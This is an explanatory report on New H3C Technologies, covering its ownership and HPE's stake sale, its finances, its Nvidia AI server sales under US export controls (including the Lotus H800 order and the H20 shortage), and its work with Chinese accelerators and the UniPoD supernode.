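# New H3C Technologies: AI servers with Nvidia and Chinese chips under US export controls

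## What H3C is, who owns it and how large it is

New H3C Technologies (新华三), or H3C, is a Chinese maker of servers, network switches and storage systems. It sells mostly inside China, to government bodies, telecom carriers, banks and internet companies. Unisplendour (紫光股份), which trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange, controls H3C and reports its results. Among H3C's products are AI servers, machines that train or run AI models and that each hold several accelerators, often eight. An accelerator is a chip that carries out a great many multiplications at once, which is most of the work of a neural network. H3C does not make accelerators. It buys them from Nvidia and from Chinese chip designers, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which Nvidia chips may go to China. (One H3C subsidiary, a chip designer, is itself on the US Entity List, whose members may not receive items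 under US export rules without a licence.)

Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for China to comply with US export controls. The H800 is a version of the H100, Nvidia's top chip of 2022, with slower links to neighbouring chips. It complied with the 2022 rules, but new rules barred it in October 2023. Nvidia followed it with the H20, which has much less computing power but plenty of fast memory. Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the best-known Chinese substitute.

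### What a server maker adds to a chip

Nvidia commonly sells server makers a finished board with eight linked accelerators. The server maker, or original equipment manufacturer (OEM), builds the rest of the machine: a second board with ordinary processors and memory, which fetch data and pass it to the accelerators, plus network cards, disks, power supplies and a case. The eight accelerators give off several kilowatts of heat. Fans can remove it, but denser machines need liquid, which runs through metal plates against the chips. Unisplendour's *二零二六年半年度报告* (2026), its report for January to June, lists a cooling system of this kind among H3C's products.

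Large models need thousands of accelerators, and the servers must exchange results constantly during training, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. H3C makes network switches as well as servers, which gives it an advantage over firms that only assemble servers. It also supplies software. Unisplendour's *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票预案（二次修订稿）* (2026), a plan for a share placement, describes a controller inside each server that monitors the machine and lets operators diagnose faults, and a platform called AMPHA that divides a cluster's computing power among users and jobs. The group provides support through nearly 30,000 distributors and more than 40 offices in China.

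Rivals can buy the same accelerators, though, which make up most of the price of an AI server. H3C's margins on computing products are thin.

### From Huawei-3Com to Unisplendour

The Chinese telecom company Huawei and the American network-equipment maker 3Com set up H3C in Hong Kong on 29 October 2003 as a joint venture called Huawei-3Com. 3Com later bought out Huawei, and HP acquired H3C when it bought 3Com in 2010.

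In May 2015 HP agreed to sell 51% of H3C to Unisplendour, then part of the business holdings of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The deal also moved HP's Chinese server, storage and services business into H3C, which is how the network company became a large server maker. HP split in two later that year, and one of the resulting companies, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), took over the H3C stake. HPE completed the sale in May 2016 and kept 49%.

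### HPE's exit

A 2016 shareholders' agreement let HPE require Unisplendour to buy its H3C shares between May 2019 and April 2022. The two sides extended the period to the end of 2022, and HPE gave notice on 30 December, the day before its right lapsed. In May 2023 they signed a contract for HPE's entire 49% stake at $3.5 billion, but the sale never happened. A year later they replaced the contract with one for 30%, and agreed that either side could force a sale of the remaining 19% after a waiting period of a little over a year.

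| Step | Stake in H3C | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract of May 2023 | 49% | $3.5 billion | Replaced in May 2024 |
| Sale of September 2024 | 30% | $2.14 billion | Closed; Unisplendour rose from 51% to 81% |
| Sale of 13 May 2026 | 13.8% | $986.8 million | Closed; Unisplendour and six Chinese investors bought |
| Last sale, May–June 2026 | 5.2% | $370.4 million | Closed; Unisplendour reached 87.98% |

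The price per share was $735.99 at every step, so HPE received about $3.5 billion in total, the same amount as in the abandoned contract. It did not receive the last of the money until 2026.

In the final stage of HPE's sale, the contracts and the closings divided the 19% stake differently. In November 2025 HPE signed one set of contracts for 10% and another for 9%. CRN's *HPE Sells Nearly $1B Stake In H3C Tech* (2026) quotes HPE's filing with the US securities regulator, in which HPE reported 13.8% as just sold and 5.2% as still pending. The individual purchases in the placement plan explain the difference. The six outside investors' shares and Unisplendour's smaller purchase add up to 13.8% and $986.8 million. The remaining 5.2% is Unisplendour's larger purchase, of 503,230 shares for $370.4 million.

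That last sale has closed. Wallstreetcn's *紫光股份：预计前三季度归母净利润24.2亿元-30.6亿元，同比增长72.38%-117.97%* (2026), a summary of a company forecast, dates completion to the end of May. Unisplendour's half-year report dates the transfer and the change in H3C's share register to June. HPE no longer owns any of H3C, and Unisplendour holds 87.98% through a wholly owned subsidiary.

The six investors own the other 12.02%. The largest of them, Beijing Xinhua Zhilian, has 3.64%, and China CITIC Financial Asset Management has 2.65%. Unisplendour's accounts for June 2026 include a new liability for options over 10.06% of H3C, which matches the combined holdings of all six except a fund in Ningbo. If Unisplendour buys those shares, it will own nearly the whole company.

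### Who controls Unisplendour

Unisplendour's largest shareholder is a holding company, Tibet Unisplendour Communications, with 28.00%. No other shareholder had as much as 2% at the end of June 2026. According to Unisplendour's *概要* (2025), the summary of a draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing, Beijing Zhiguangxin owns all of New Unigroup, which owns all of Beijing Unisplendour Communications, which owns all of the Tibet company. Zhiguangxin has 12 shareholders. According to the draft, none of them, alone or together, can control a majority of its votes or decide who forms the majority of its board. Unisplendour therefore reports that it has no "actual controller", the Chinese legal term for whoever ultimately directs a company.

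New Unigroup used to be Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate in which Tsinghua University held 51% through its investment company. Unigroup borrowed heavily to buy other firms, defaulted on bonds in late 2020 and entered a court-supervised bankruptcy restructuring in 2021. Zhiguangxin, a company that a group of investors had formed for the purpose, took over all of Unigroup's shares in July 2022, ending the university's stake.

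H3C is no longer a Tsinghua company. Its only remaining links to the university are its history and Unisplendour's registered office, which is still the Unisplendour Building at Tsinghua University. It is less clear whether H3C can be called a private company. The half-year report classes the Tibet company as a domestic non-state shareholder, but according to a footnote this status is changing.

Unisplendour's chairman, Yu Yingtao, left on 26 June 2026, the same month HPE completed its exit. The company cited personal reasons. Li Tao, who had been a director only since April, succeeded him three days later.

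### A dropped listing and a share placement

Unisplendour's net assets fell from RMB 40.0 billion at the end of 2023 to RMB 16.1 billion a year later. In its Hong Kong draft, the company attributed the fall mainly to buying HPE's 30% stake in H3C. By the end of 2025, its liabilities were more than 80% of its assets.

On 11 February 2026, Unisplendour's board voted nine to none to abandon the Hong Kong listing, which would have brought in new capital. The company's *第九届董事会第二十次会议决议公告* (2026) gives only general reasons, strategic planning and the interests of shareholders, and does not link the decision to export controls.

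At the same meeting, the board planned a placement in Shenzhen, a sale of new shares to no more than 35 investors, with an initial ceiling of RMB 5.57 billion. Unisplendour lowered the ceiling to RMB 5.41 billion in August, according to its *关于调整2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票方案的公告* (2026). Most of the reduction came about because the H3C shares cost fewer renminbi than Unisplendour had budgeted at the November 2025 exchange rate.

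Unisplendour has earmarked RMB 3.39 billion of the placement proceeds to cover its purchase of the 6.98% stake in H3C and RMB 1.62 billion to repay bank loans. The remaining RMB 0.4 billion, about 7% of the total, is for research equipment. The purchase did not depend on the placement, since Unisplendour paid HPE first from its own funds and loans.

Unisplendour's *关于向特定对象发行股票申请获得深圳证券交易所受理的公告* (2026) announced in late August that the Shenzhen exchange had accepted the application for review. The placement then still needed the exchange's approval and registration by the national securities regulator. If Unisplendour issues the maximum of 430 million shares, the Tibet company's stake will drop to 24.34%, but it will still be the largest shareholder by a wide margin.

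### Revenue

H3C had revenue of RMB 75.98 billion in 2025, or roughly $10.7 billion at the late November 2025 exchange rate, and a net profit of RMB 3.15 billion. Yang (2026), in *紫光股份2026年三季归母净利润同比大增98%*, put its revenue for January to September 2026 at RMB 80.98 billion, up 35.83% on the same months of 2025 and already more than in all of that year. Profit grew more slowly, by 23.92%, to RMB 3.13 billion. Business abroad brought in RMB 4.79 billion, about 6% of revenue, so H3C still sells mostly in China.

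Unisplendour's revenue is larger than H3C's and easy to confuse with it. Zou (2026) reported in *紫光股份2026年前三季度归母净利润27.73亿元，同比增长97.53%* that Unisplendour's revenue for the same nine months was RMB 102.16 billion. Much of the difference comes from a distribution business that resells other companies' products, including Lenovo's and Dell's. Neither company's revenue figure separates AI servers from ordinary ones, or servers with Nvidia chips from servers with Chinese chips.

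### How far "leading" is true

Unisplendour describes itself as a leader in digital and AI solutions. The rankings it cites come from the research firms Frost & Sullivan and IDC, which measure different things.

| What the ranking counts, in China | Firm | Period | Share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure, by revenue | Frost & Sullivan | 2024 | 8.2% | 2nd |
| x86 servers | IDC | 2025 | 12.5% | 3rd |
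| x86 servers | IDC | First quarter of 2026 | 14.9% | 2nd |
| Ethernet switches | IDC | 2025 | 34.5% | 2nd |
| Ethernet switches | IDC | First quarter of 2026 | 36.6% | 1st |

H3C has about a third of the Chinese switch market and ranks at or near the top. It is also one of several large server suppliers, with between a twelfth and a seventh of the market, depending on the source and what it counts.

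The 8.2% covers the whole Unisplendour group and a broad category of equipment. IDC's server figures cover only machines whose main processors use the x86 design of Intel and AMD, whatever accelerators they contain. Unisplendour's *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集资金使用可行性分析报告（二次修订稿）* (2026) includes the 2025 figures. An AI server with Nvidia accelerators and Intel processors counts as x86, while one that pairs Ascend accelerators with Huawei's own processors does not. As Chinese buyers move to all-Chinese machines, an x86 ranking covers less of what they buy. The rise from third place to second is also based on a single quarter, and a few large orders from internet companies can change one quarter's figures.

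None of these rankings covers AI servers separately, though they are the product that matters most here. The closest evidence is Unisplendour's statement in its half-year report that the group's AI computing hardware is among the leaders in market share with internet customers. Unisplendour gave no figure and named no competitors. The obvious competitors are Inspur (long China's largest server maker), Lenovo, and xFusion (the x86 server business that Huawei sold in 2021). Huawei supplies chips to H3C and also competes with it by selling complete Ascend systems.

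## Selling Nvidia servers: the H800 contract of 2023 and the H20 shortage of 2025

Lotus Holdings, an H3C customer formerly called Lotus Health, has published most of the history of a large order for Nvidia servers. The company makes monosodium glutamate and other seasonings. In 2023 it moved into compute leasing, which means buying AI servers and renting out their computing capacity.

### 330 servers for a seasoning maker

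On 27 September 2023, a Lotus subsidiary in Hangzhou ordered 330 servers from H3C Information Technology, a subsidiary of H3C. Lotus named the chip, Nvidia's H800, in its announcement of the contract, *关于全资子公司签订采购合同的公告* (2023). Each server had eight H800s and cost RMB 2.1 million, so the order covered 2,640 H800s and totalled RMB 693 million.

*Do investors prefer computing power?* (Zhang, 2023) reports that Lotus planned to buy about RMB 200 million of the servers in 2023 and RMB 490 million in 2024. At the contract price, the 2023 purchases would come to about 95 servers. Investors liked the plan, and Lotus's share price more than doubled in just over a month.

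On 17 October, 20 days after Lotus signed, the US government published the rules that barred the H800. The 2022 rules had covered only chips that combined high computing power with fast links, but the new rules ignored link speed. They set a limit of 4,800 on "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H800 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The H20 scores about 2,370.

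H3C delivered 12 servers on 16 November and none after that. It may have built them with chips already in China, but Lotus has not disclosed where the chips came from or when they arrived.

On 27 November Lotus's president, Cao Jiasheng, told investors that the first batch had arrived but did not say how large it was. Two days later Lotus received a warning letter from the Henan office of China's securities regulator, which ordered it to explain itself publicly. Lotus gave the details of the delivery in its reply on 2 December. It has since cited the regulator's order as the reason for its regular updates on the computing business, and outsiders can follow the H3C contract only because of those updates.

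In its update for March 2024, *关于转型算力业务相关进展情况的公告* (2024), Lotus reported that 318 servers were still undelivered and had no delivery date. It blamed tighter US sanctions and warned that a shortage of AI chips could stop its supplier from delivering steadily. Lotus repeated the warning almost word for word in its update of November 2024.

How the contract ended is unclear. Lotus no longer listed it among open purchases in its updates of January 2025 and July 2026. Lotus had earlier disclosed that it cancelled two much smaller orders with other suppliers by mutual agreement, but no similar notice for the H3C order is known. The contract was most likely cancelled or lapsed between the end of November 2024 and late January 2025. Lotus had little to recover, since it had paid H3C nothing in advance for the undelivered machines.

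### What Lotus bought instead

The ban stopped H3C's deliveries, but Lotus kept buying expensive servers elsewhere. According to its reply to the Shanghai stock exchange, *关于上海证券交易所对公司股票期权激励计划相关事项的问询函的回复公告* (2024), Lotus had received 556 GPU servers by the end of August 2024. About 400 were cheap machines, some with consumer graphics cards. Another 142, from suppliers that Lotus identifies only by letters, cost RMB 2.4 million to RMB 3.02 million each, 14% to 44% more than H3C's price.

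Lotus does not name the chips in these servers, but one of its leases covers 60 servers with a combined 463.8 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), or about 7.7 petaflops per server. Eight H800s or H100s deliver about 7.9 petaflops in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and eight H20s about 1.2. The similarity to the H800 and H100 figure suggests that Lotus obtained chips of the barred class after the ban. This is not proof, because Lotus does not give the type of arithmetic behind its figure, and it could have obtained chips that were already in China.

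Some of the new suppliers were small. One, with registered capital of RMB 16.64 million, started doing business with Lotus in January 2024 and sold it RMB 107.54 million of equipment in the first half of that year.

The higher prices hurt Lotus's business case. In January 2024 it leased out servers at RMB 75,000 a month each, and by its own simple calculation it would need 35 to 38 months to recover their cost. At the same rent, it would have recovered the cost of a RMB 2.1 million H3C server in about 26 months. By August, Lotus was signing leases at around RMB 60,000 a month, and its computing subsidiary had lost RMB 3.98 million since the start of the year.

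### The H20 notice of March 2025

Once the H800 was no longer available, the H20 became the strongest Nvidia chip that H3C could legally buy for the Chinese market. On 25 March 2025, H3C warned customers that it was running out of H20s. Yang and Wu confirm the date in *Nvidia H20 chips face Chinese supply shortage amid export concerns*. The fullest account is the Reuters story in The Edge Malaysia, *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*.

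H3C told customers that its H20 stock was nearly gone and that it expected new shipments by mid-April. It said it could not be sure of supplies after 20 April, citing geopolitical tension, changes in raw-material policy, shipping disruptions and production problems. When chips arrived, H3C would allocate them on a "profit-first" principle, starting with stable, long-term customers whose orders carried higher margins.

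The shortage followed a jump in demand. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for AI models that were cheap to run, and Chinese companies rushed to offer them to their own users. The H20 suits this work better than its low computing power suggests, because a server generating text must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so fast memory often matters more than computing speed. Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their H20 orders, but it did not report that they had ordered from H3C, which was only one of several big makers of Nvidia servers in China.

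The H20 shortage let sellers charge more. A distributor told Reuters that suppliers had promised it chips and then sold them to others at higher prices. H3C's H20 prices are not public. For a rough comparison, a ShanghaiTech University contract lists an Inspur server with eight H20s at RMB 1.702 million. That is about four-fifths of what Lotus agreed to pay for an H800 server, though the H20 server has only roughly 15% of the computing power.

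H3C is not known to have issued another such warning. TrendForce's *China's Major Server Maker Reportedly Warns of NVIDIA's H20 Shortage* (2025) is about the same notice.

The notice is hard to reconcile with Unisplendour's Hong Kong draft, in which the company said it had faced no shortage of key materials, components or finished goods between January 2022 and June 2025. H3C also failed to deliver 318 servers to Lotus in the same period. However, a warning about future deliveries is not quite an admission of a shortage, and Unisplendour was building up its stocks at the time. It may have meant that no shortage was serious enough to disrupt the whole group.

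### What Washington and Beijing have allowed since

H3C's uncertainty about late April proved justified. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send H20s to China, and Nvidia made this public on 15 April. The requirement covered chips with the H20's memory or link bandwidth, which made it useful for running models. There is no evidence that H3C knew of the decision in advance, although Reuters had reported in January that US officials were considering curbs. It is not known whether H3C's mid-April shipment arrived.

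| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts top accelerators, including the H100 | Nvidia designs the H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Bars the H800 | Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Sales to China stop |
| July 2025 | Promises to grant H20 licences | Chinese officials discourage purchases |
| January 2026 | Opens a route for the H200, with conditions | No sales by late February; limited deliveries later |

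In July 2025 the US government reversed course and promised Nvidia its H20 licences. But in August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip, partly on security grounds. In March, TrendForce had already cited a Financial Times report on Chinese energy-efficiency guidelines for new and expanded data centres, which would have stopped companies from buying the H20 if strictly enforced. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put H20 sales at about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Analysts had estimated more than $12 billion for the whole of 2024.

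The next chip, the H200, is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, and it is far more powerful than the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, and Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that the policy formally changed in January. Exporters must disclose the end users, follow rules on cloud use and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to All About Industries' *H200 in China*. These conditions would be a heavy burden on compute leasing, where the company that buys a server is not the one that uses it.

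Chinese customers had reportedly ordered about two million H200s, but Beijing was slower to approve the purchases. Fortune's *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026) cited reports that China had told companies to hold off, in the same week that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Chinese demand as "very high". On 24 February, David Peters, a US Commerce Department official, told a House committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

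Some H200 chips have since arrived. Abdullahi's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* describes a rationing policy in which Beijing lets in enough foreign hardware to keep its leading AI developers competitive and sends bulk orders to Hong Kong. The 20,000 chips are about 1% of the reported orders and would fill 2,500 servers at eight chips each.

No report identifies H3C as the maker of servers for those H200s, and H3C has not announced an H200 contract. It could be involved in the trade, because it has been one of Nvidia's main server partners in China, but that is an inference.

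Smaller Nvidia sales continue. In a 2026 public contract, ShanghaiTech University bought two H3C UniServer R5300 servers and eight Nvidia cards through a reseller. The contract does not list the cards' model, but each has at least 48 gigabytes of memory and cost RMB 59,732.50. Together the cards cost RMB 477,860, 15 times as much as the two basic servers that hold them. The purchase shows that H3C servers with Nvidia cards are still on sale, but it is too small to show whether there are enough cards for large clusters.

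### What the trade earns

Unisplendour's Hong Kong draft gives separate figures for computing products of the group's own design, a business that is almost entirely H3C's. The figures include ordinary servers and AI servers with Chinese chips, so they are only an upper limit on sales of Nvidia-based servers.

| Period | Computing revenue (RMB billion) | Gross profit (RMB billion) | Gross margin |
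|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21.4 | 1.92 | 9.0% |
| 2023 | 27.7 | 2.86 | 10.3% |
| 2024 | 31.9 | 1.96 | 6.1% |
| First half of 2024 | 14.4 | 1.15 | 8.0% |
| First half of 2025 | 23.8 | 1.46 | 6.1% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of the goods, but before paying for research, sales staff and interest. In 2024, computing revenue rose by 15% while gross profit fell by almost a third. In the first half of 2025, revenue rose by RMB 9.46 billion from a year earlier, but gross profit rose by only RMB 314 million, or about 3 fen for each extra yuan of revenue.

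Networking is much more profitable than computing. In the first half of 2025 it had a gross margin of 42.2% and earned RMB 4.11 billion in gross profit, nearly three times as much as computing, on well under half the revenue. Unisplendour attributes the high margins on network equipment to its own operating system and product design.

Unisplendour attributes the low computing margins to fierce competition, expensive components and the bargaining power of large internet companies. The group offers these companies attractive prices to win their big orders. According to the draft's summary, the share of Unisplendour's revenue from its five largest customers rose from 25.0% in 2022 to 30.1% in 2024 and 42.8% in the first half of 2025. The largest customer alone accounted for 13.8% in that half, or about RMB 6.5 billion. Unisplendour does not name these customers there, but it links its growth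 in computing to internet companies and demand for AI servers.

A shortage should give the seller more power over price, and the profit-first rule in the H20 notice shows that H3C clearly meant to use it. Yet the computing margin for January to June 2025, the half-year in which H3C sent the notice, was no higher than in 2024. Any gain on scarce H20s was too small to lift the average, or lower prices on other servers cancelled it out. The rule may also have favoured buyers other than the internet giants, who place large orders but pay low prices.

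The Lotus contract looks minor by comparison. The 318 missing servers would have brought in about RMB 590 million before value-added tax, around 2% of H3C's computing revenue in 2023. At that year's average margin, H3C lost roughly RMB 61 million in gross profit. Its computing business still grew in 2024 despite the H800 ban.

Unisplendour's more recent accounts are less detailed, and its half-year report for 2026 combines computing with networking, storage and other products. Revenue from this category rose by 41.3% to RMB 50.9 billion, while its gross margin fell by 2.77 percentage points to 15.28%. A growing share of servers in sales or lower margins on servers could explain this pattern, but the combined figures cannot be used to separate the two effects.

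The growth also ties up a lot of cash, because H3C has to pay for components before its customers pay for finished machines. Unisplendour's operations used RMB 4.21 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, up from RMB 2.82 billion a year earlier, even though its profit doubled. The company attributed the increase mainly to higher payments for purchases. It also wrote down its assets by RMB 676 million, more than twice as much as a year before, mainly because H3C's inventory had lost value. With gross margins of around 6%, H3C has little profit to absorb losses from buying the wrong chips or buying them at the wrong time.

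## Servers with Ascend and other Chinese chips

At Unisplendour's online results briefing in May 2025, four weeks after Nvidia disclosed that H20 exports needed a licence, an investor asked how the company would keep sales growing. Unisplendour answered that it was adapting more products to Chinese chips to guard against supply risks. A year later, H3C was advertising AI systems that accept accelerators from several makers. It is harder to establish which Chinese accelerators H3C puts in its servers.

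### What H3C offers

Huawei ships more accelerators than any other Chinese company, according to *审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), the chip designer Enflame's answers to the Shanghai stock exchange about its planned listing. Smaller Chinese suppliers include Kunlunxin, Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame. Huawei and Hygon also make CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators; Huawei's are called Kunpeng. A "domestic" server may therefore have a Chinese CPU but no Chinese accelerator.

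| H3C product | Date | Contents | Chinese chip maker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-governance appliance | By May 2025 | Chinese accelerator cards and a large AI model | No |
| UniServer R5350 G6 | Undated | Several types of accelerator card | No |
| UniServer R5300 G7 | Undated | Up to eight GPUs, Intel CPUs | No |
| UniPoD S80000 | May 2026 | 32 to 1,024 accelerators | No |
| UniServer R4930 G7 | By mid-2026 | A new Chinese CPU | No |

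The appliance is the clearest case of a machine with Chinese accelerators. Unisplendour told investors in May 2025 that the group had launched it with partners, but did not name the card. Red Hat's catalogue entry *H3C UniServer R5350 G6* and H3C's page for the R5300 G7 describe conventional AI servers and do not link them to a Chinese chip. The R4930 G7, which has a Chinese CPU, earned top ratings for computing efficiency and energy saving in an industry test, according to Unisplendour's half-year report, but those ratings give no information about accelerators.

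It is unclear whether H3C sells Ascend servers. It could build complete machines around Huawei's modules, resell Huawei's own servers, or only support Ascend in its management software. The evidence is strongest for software support, but even that is indirect. Yu Yingtao, then H3C's chief executive, told a Beijing conference on 8 May 2026 that H3C's cloud platform manages more than 100 kinds of GPU and NPU (*NAVIGATE 2026领航者峰会于英涛演讲实录丨算力×联接 AI×未来*, 2026, reposted by datayuan). Huawei calls its Ascend chips NPUs, or neural processing units, but other companies use the term too.

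No H3C server model with an Ascend accelerator is publicly known, nor is a resale agreement with Huawei. Huawei plausibly supplies H3C with accelerators, but this is an inference. There are also no publicly known H3C models with accelerators from Kunlunxin, Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads or Enflame. H3C may well sell machines with some of these chips, since server makers often leave the accelerator's name out of their publicity.

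### The UniPoD supernode

H3C's most ambitious multi-vendor product is the UniPoD S80000, a supernode. A supernode connects dozens or hundreds of accelerators with links fast enough for them to work as one large machine. *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (Chen, 2026) cites a stricter definition from a July 2026 industry white paper that also requires the machines to share a single memory address space, so that one chip can read another's memory directly.

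The basic unit of the UniPoD is a liquid-cooled node with one CPU and four accelerators. A cabinet holds up to 128 accelerators, or 32 nodes. UniPoD systems range from 32 accelerators to 1,024, which would fill eight cabinets at that density, and H3C advertises expansion to 16,384. Network switches link the accelerators, using chips that carry 102.4 terabits per second.

Each cabinet can draw more than 350 kilowatts through an 800-volt direct-current supply, according to *NAVIGATE 2026* (2026), H3C's announcement for customers abroad. That is about 2.7 kilowatts for each of the 128 accelerators, including a share of the CPUs and other parts. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts. H3C has probably left room for chips that use much more power than those on sale in China today.

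H3C claims that the UniPoD improves training performance by 70% and triples the performance of inference, the running of a finished model. It also claims four times the cluster bandwidth of a traditional design at 256 accelerators and more than ten times at 1,024. H3C published no test results with these claims and did not name the accelerator, the AI model or the machine it used for comparison. It attributes the inference gain to better software, so that figure is not evidence for the hardware links.

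### How more chips make up for weaker ones

A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split it across many. Each accelerator calculates its part of a layer, and then they exchange results before any of them can start the next layer. In an ordinary cluster, the eight accelerators inside a server exchange data quickly, but traffic between servers goes over a slower network. A buyer needs more accelerators for the same job if they are weaker, so more of the traffic leaves the server and the accelerators spend longer waiting.

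The useful computing power of a cluster is roughly the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the fraction of that speed the cluster achieves in practice. Huawei's Atlas 950 supernode has 1,024 Ascend chips and a peak of one quintillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Huxiu's *国产AI芯片竞争从单卡转向系统级* (2026). That is about 980 trillion per chip, half the peak speed of an H800, so two Ascend chips match one H800 at peak. But if the Nvidia cluster achieves 40% of its peak and the larger Ascend cluster only 30%, the buyer needs 2.7 Ascend chips for each H800. A supernode is meant to recover that lost efficiency by using fast links to connect hundreds of chips instead of eight.

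Faster links can speed up training only so much. Chen reports a Huawei simulation in which communication between chips took more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. If the share were exactly 40%, removing all of that delay would make training 67% faster, and halving it would make training 25% faster. Yu's own figure for clusters of 10,000 accelerators was that network congestion wastes over 30% of computing power, which implies a maximum speedup of about 43%. H3C's claimed 70% is therefore hard to explain by better links alone, unless its comparison machine had an unusually slow network. Software changes or faster storage may account for part of it.

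Faster links do not make the chips more efficient, and a bigger machine has more parts that can fail. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (Tao, 2026) cites Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, which used about 16,000 accelerators and stopped 419 times in 54 days. H3C claims that its system spends over 96% of training time on productive work, helped by software that quickly saves the state of a job.

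### Power, cables and price

Air cooling can handle about 10 to 15 kilowatts per cabinet, according to Huxiu, so most existing Chinese data centres cannot cool a UniPoD cabinet at full power. Converting a data centre to liquid cooling means shutting down the services that run there. Huawei sells an air-cooled supernode for customers who cannot convert.

Distance is another constraint, because copper cables carry these signals reliably for only about three metres. Optical links reach tens of metres, but they cost more and use power of their own. Huawei's newer Ascend 960 supernode can link 4,096 chips. Its 5,500 new optical engines replace 48,000 ordinary modules and cut power use by more than 550 kilowatts, according to ZOL's *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* (2026), a Huawei press release.

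Supernodes usually cost more than ordinary servers with the same number of accelerators, as Zhao (2026) reports in *2026年下半年，算力竞赛为何突然转向超节点？*. An H3C employee argued in the article that the higher price is worth paying because customers can fit more computing power into limited space. That holds for a large internet company with full data centres, but many other buyers do not need a supernode. People in the industry told Huxiu that most commercial uses require only 8 to 16 accelerators, which one or two ordinary servers can hold.

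### Moving software off Nvidia

Most Chinese customers built their models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls hundreds of small routines, known as operators, for steps such as multiplying matrices. CUDA supplies fast versions of these operators for Nvidia chips. A customer who switches to another maker's chips needs that maker's operators and compiler, plus a library that handles communication between chips. Engineers must rewrite any missing operators for the new chip, check that the model is still accurate, and tune it until it runs fast enough.

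Estimates of the effort migration takes vary widely. Huxiu describes it as costly, risky custom work. Enflame told the Shanghai exchange that one person can move a moderately complex CUDA application to its chips in one day. Enflame sells chips, so it has a reason to give a low estimate, and its examples are simple, such as a feature that changes people's clothes in a camera app. It has also written about 1,600 optimised operators, so most of the work is already done for a customer with a common model. A company that has many custom operators, or that trains models across thousands of chips, would have much more work to do.

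The difficulty of migration also depends on the chip. MetaX and Moore Threads design their software to be compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, while Enflame uses its own platform instead. Migration has become easier in general because Chinese developers have converged on about ten main base models, all built on the Transformer architecture.

H3C can earn money from this problem. It runs a test centre, which it calls a chip-model community, where customers can try Chinese chips with different models. Yu said in May 2026 that the centre covered more than 10 chip models and more than 90 large AI models, and had produced 5,000 recommended combinations. This is better evidence than anything in H3C's server catalogue that the company works with a range of Chinese accelerators, but it is not evidence of sales.

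### Why state buyers want Chinese chips

Telecom carriers, government bodies and state-owned companies often accept a slower chip if it is Chinese. Enflame attributes this to the state's policy of technological self-reliance and concern about hardware security. The policy, known as *xinchuang*, aims to replace foreign information technology. US export controls strengthen the case for it, because a buyer that depends on Nvidia can lose its supply at short notice, as Lotus did. Some buyers also want the CPU, operating system and other software to be Chinese.

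The work these customers do also suits Chinese chips. Buyers outside the internet industry accounted for 47% of China's RMB 378.4 billion accelerator market in 2025, and about 70% of their demand was for inference, according to research firm figures cited by Enflame. Inference is less demanding than training because a smaller group of chips can usually handle it. Enflame acknowledged in April 2026 that foreign chips still dominated the training of models with a trillion parameters or more, but this is starting to change. Baidu told Zhao that it had trained an important version of its Ernie 5.1 model entirely on Chinese hardware.

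The most specific evidence of H3C's business in this market concerns telecom carriers. In its half-year report, Unisplendour names seven provincial or city branches of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom whose domestic-technology AI computing centres it helped to build, among them Guangdong Telecom and Henan Unicom. It gives no amounts and does not say what it supplied. It also lists six tenders the group won from carriers and the tower company China Tower. Only one, China Telecom's purchase of high-performance servers for 2026–2027, is for servers. Two are for switches, two for firewalls and one for data-centre modules. H3C may therefore have supplied some of the AI centres with switches and firewalls for other companies' servers.

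Unisplendour also reports AI servers in large-scale use at banks, insurers and brokers, and a cloud system for Xiamen University built entirely on Chinese technology. It does not name the accelerators in any of these projects.

### Huawei as supplier and rival

H3C's strategy is to sell whichever chip a customer wants and can get. This strategy gives H3C some protection from US export controls and appeals to chip designers without a large sales force. Enflame, for example, sometimes supplies cards to server makers that have won a tender.

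Huawei is the most important chip supplier in this market and the most awkward for H3C to depend on. It launched its supernode design together with cards, modules, servers and complete clusters, and said it wanted to work with more companies in the industry (Huawei, 2025). H3C could in principle buy the modules and build its own Ascend machines, but it would then compete for the same customers as Huawei, which sets the price of the chips and decides who gets them first.

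Huawei is also far ahead in supernodes. By July 2026 it had installed more than 750 of its earlier model, which holds 384 chips. That would be about 288,000 chips if every system was full. H3C has published no installation figure for the UniPoD. Enflame told the exchange that one competitor, which it calls "Company A", dominates sales to carriers and state enterprises. Enflame describes a company with deep government ties and its own complete range of hardware and software, which fits Huawei.

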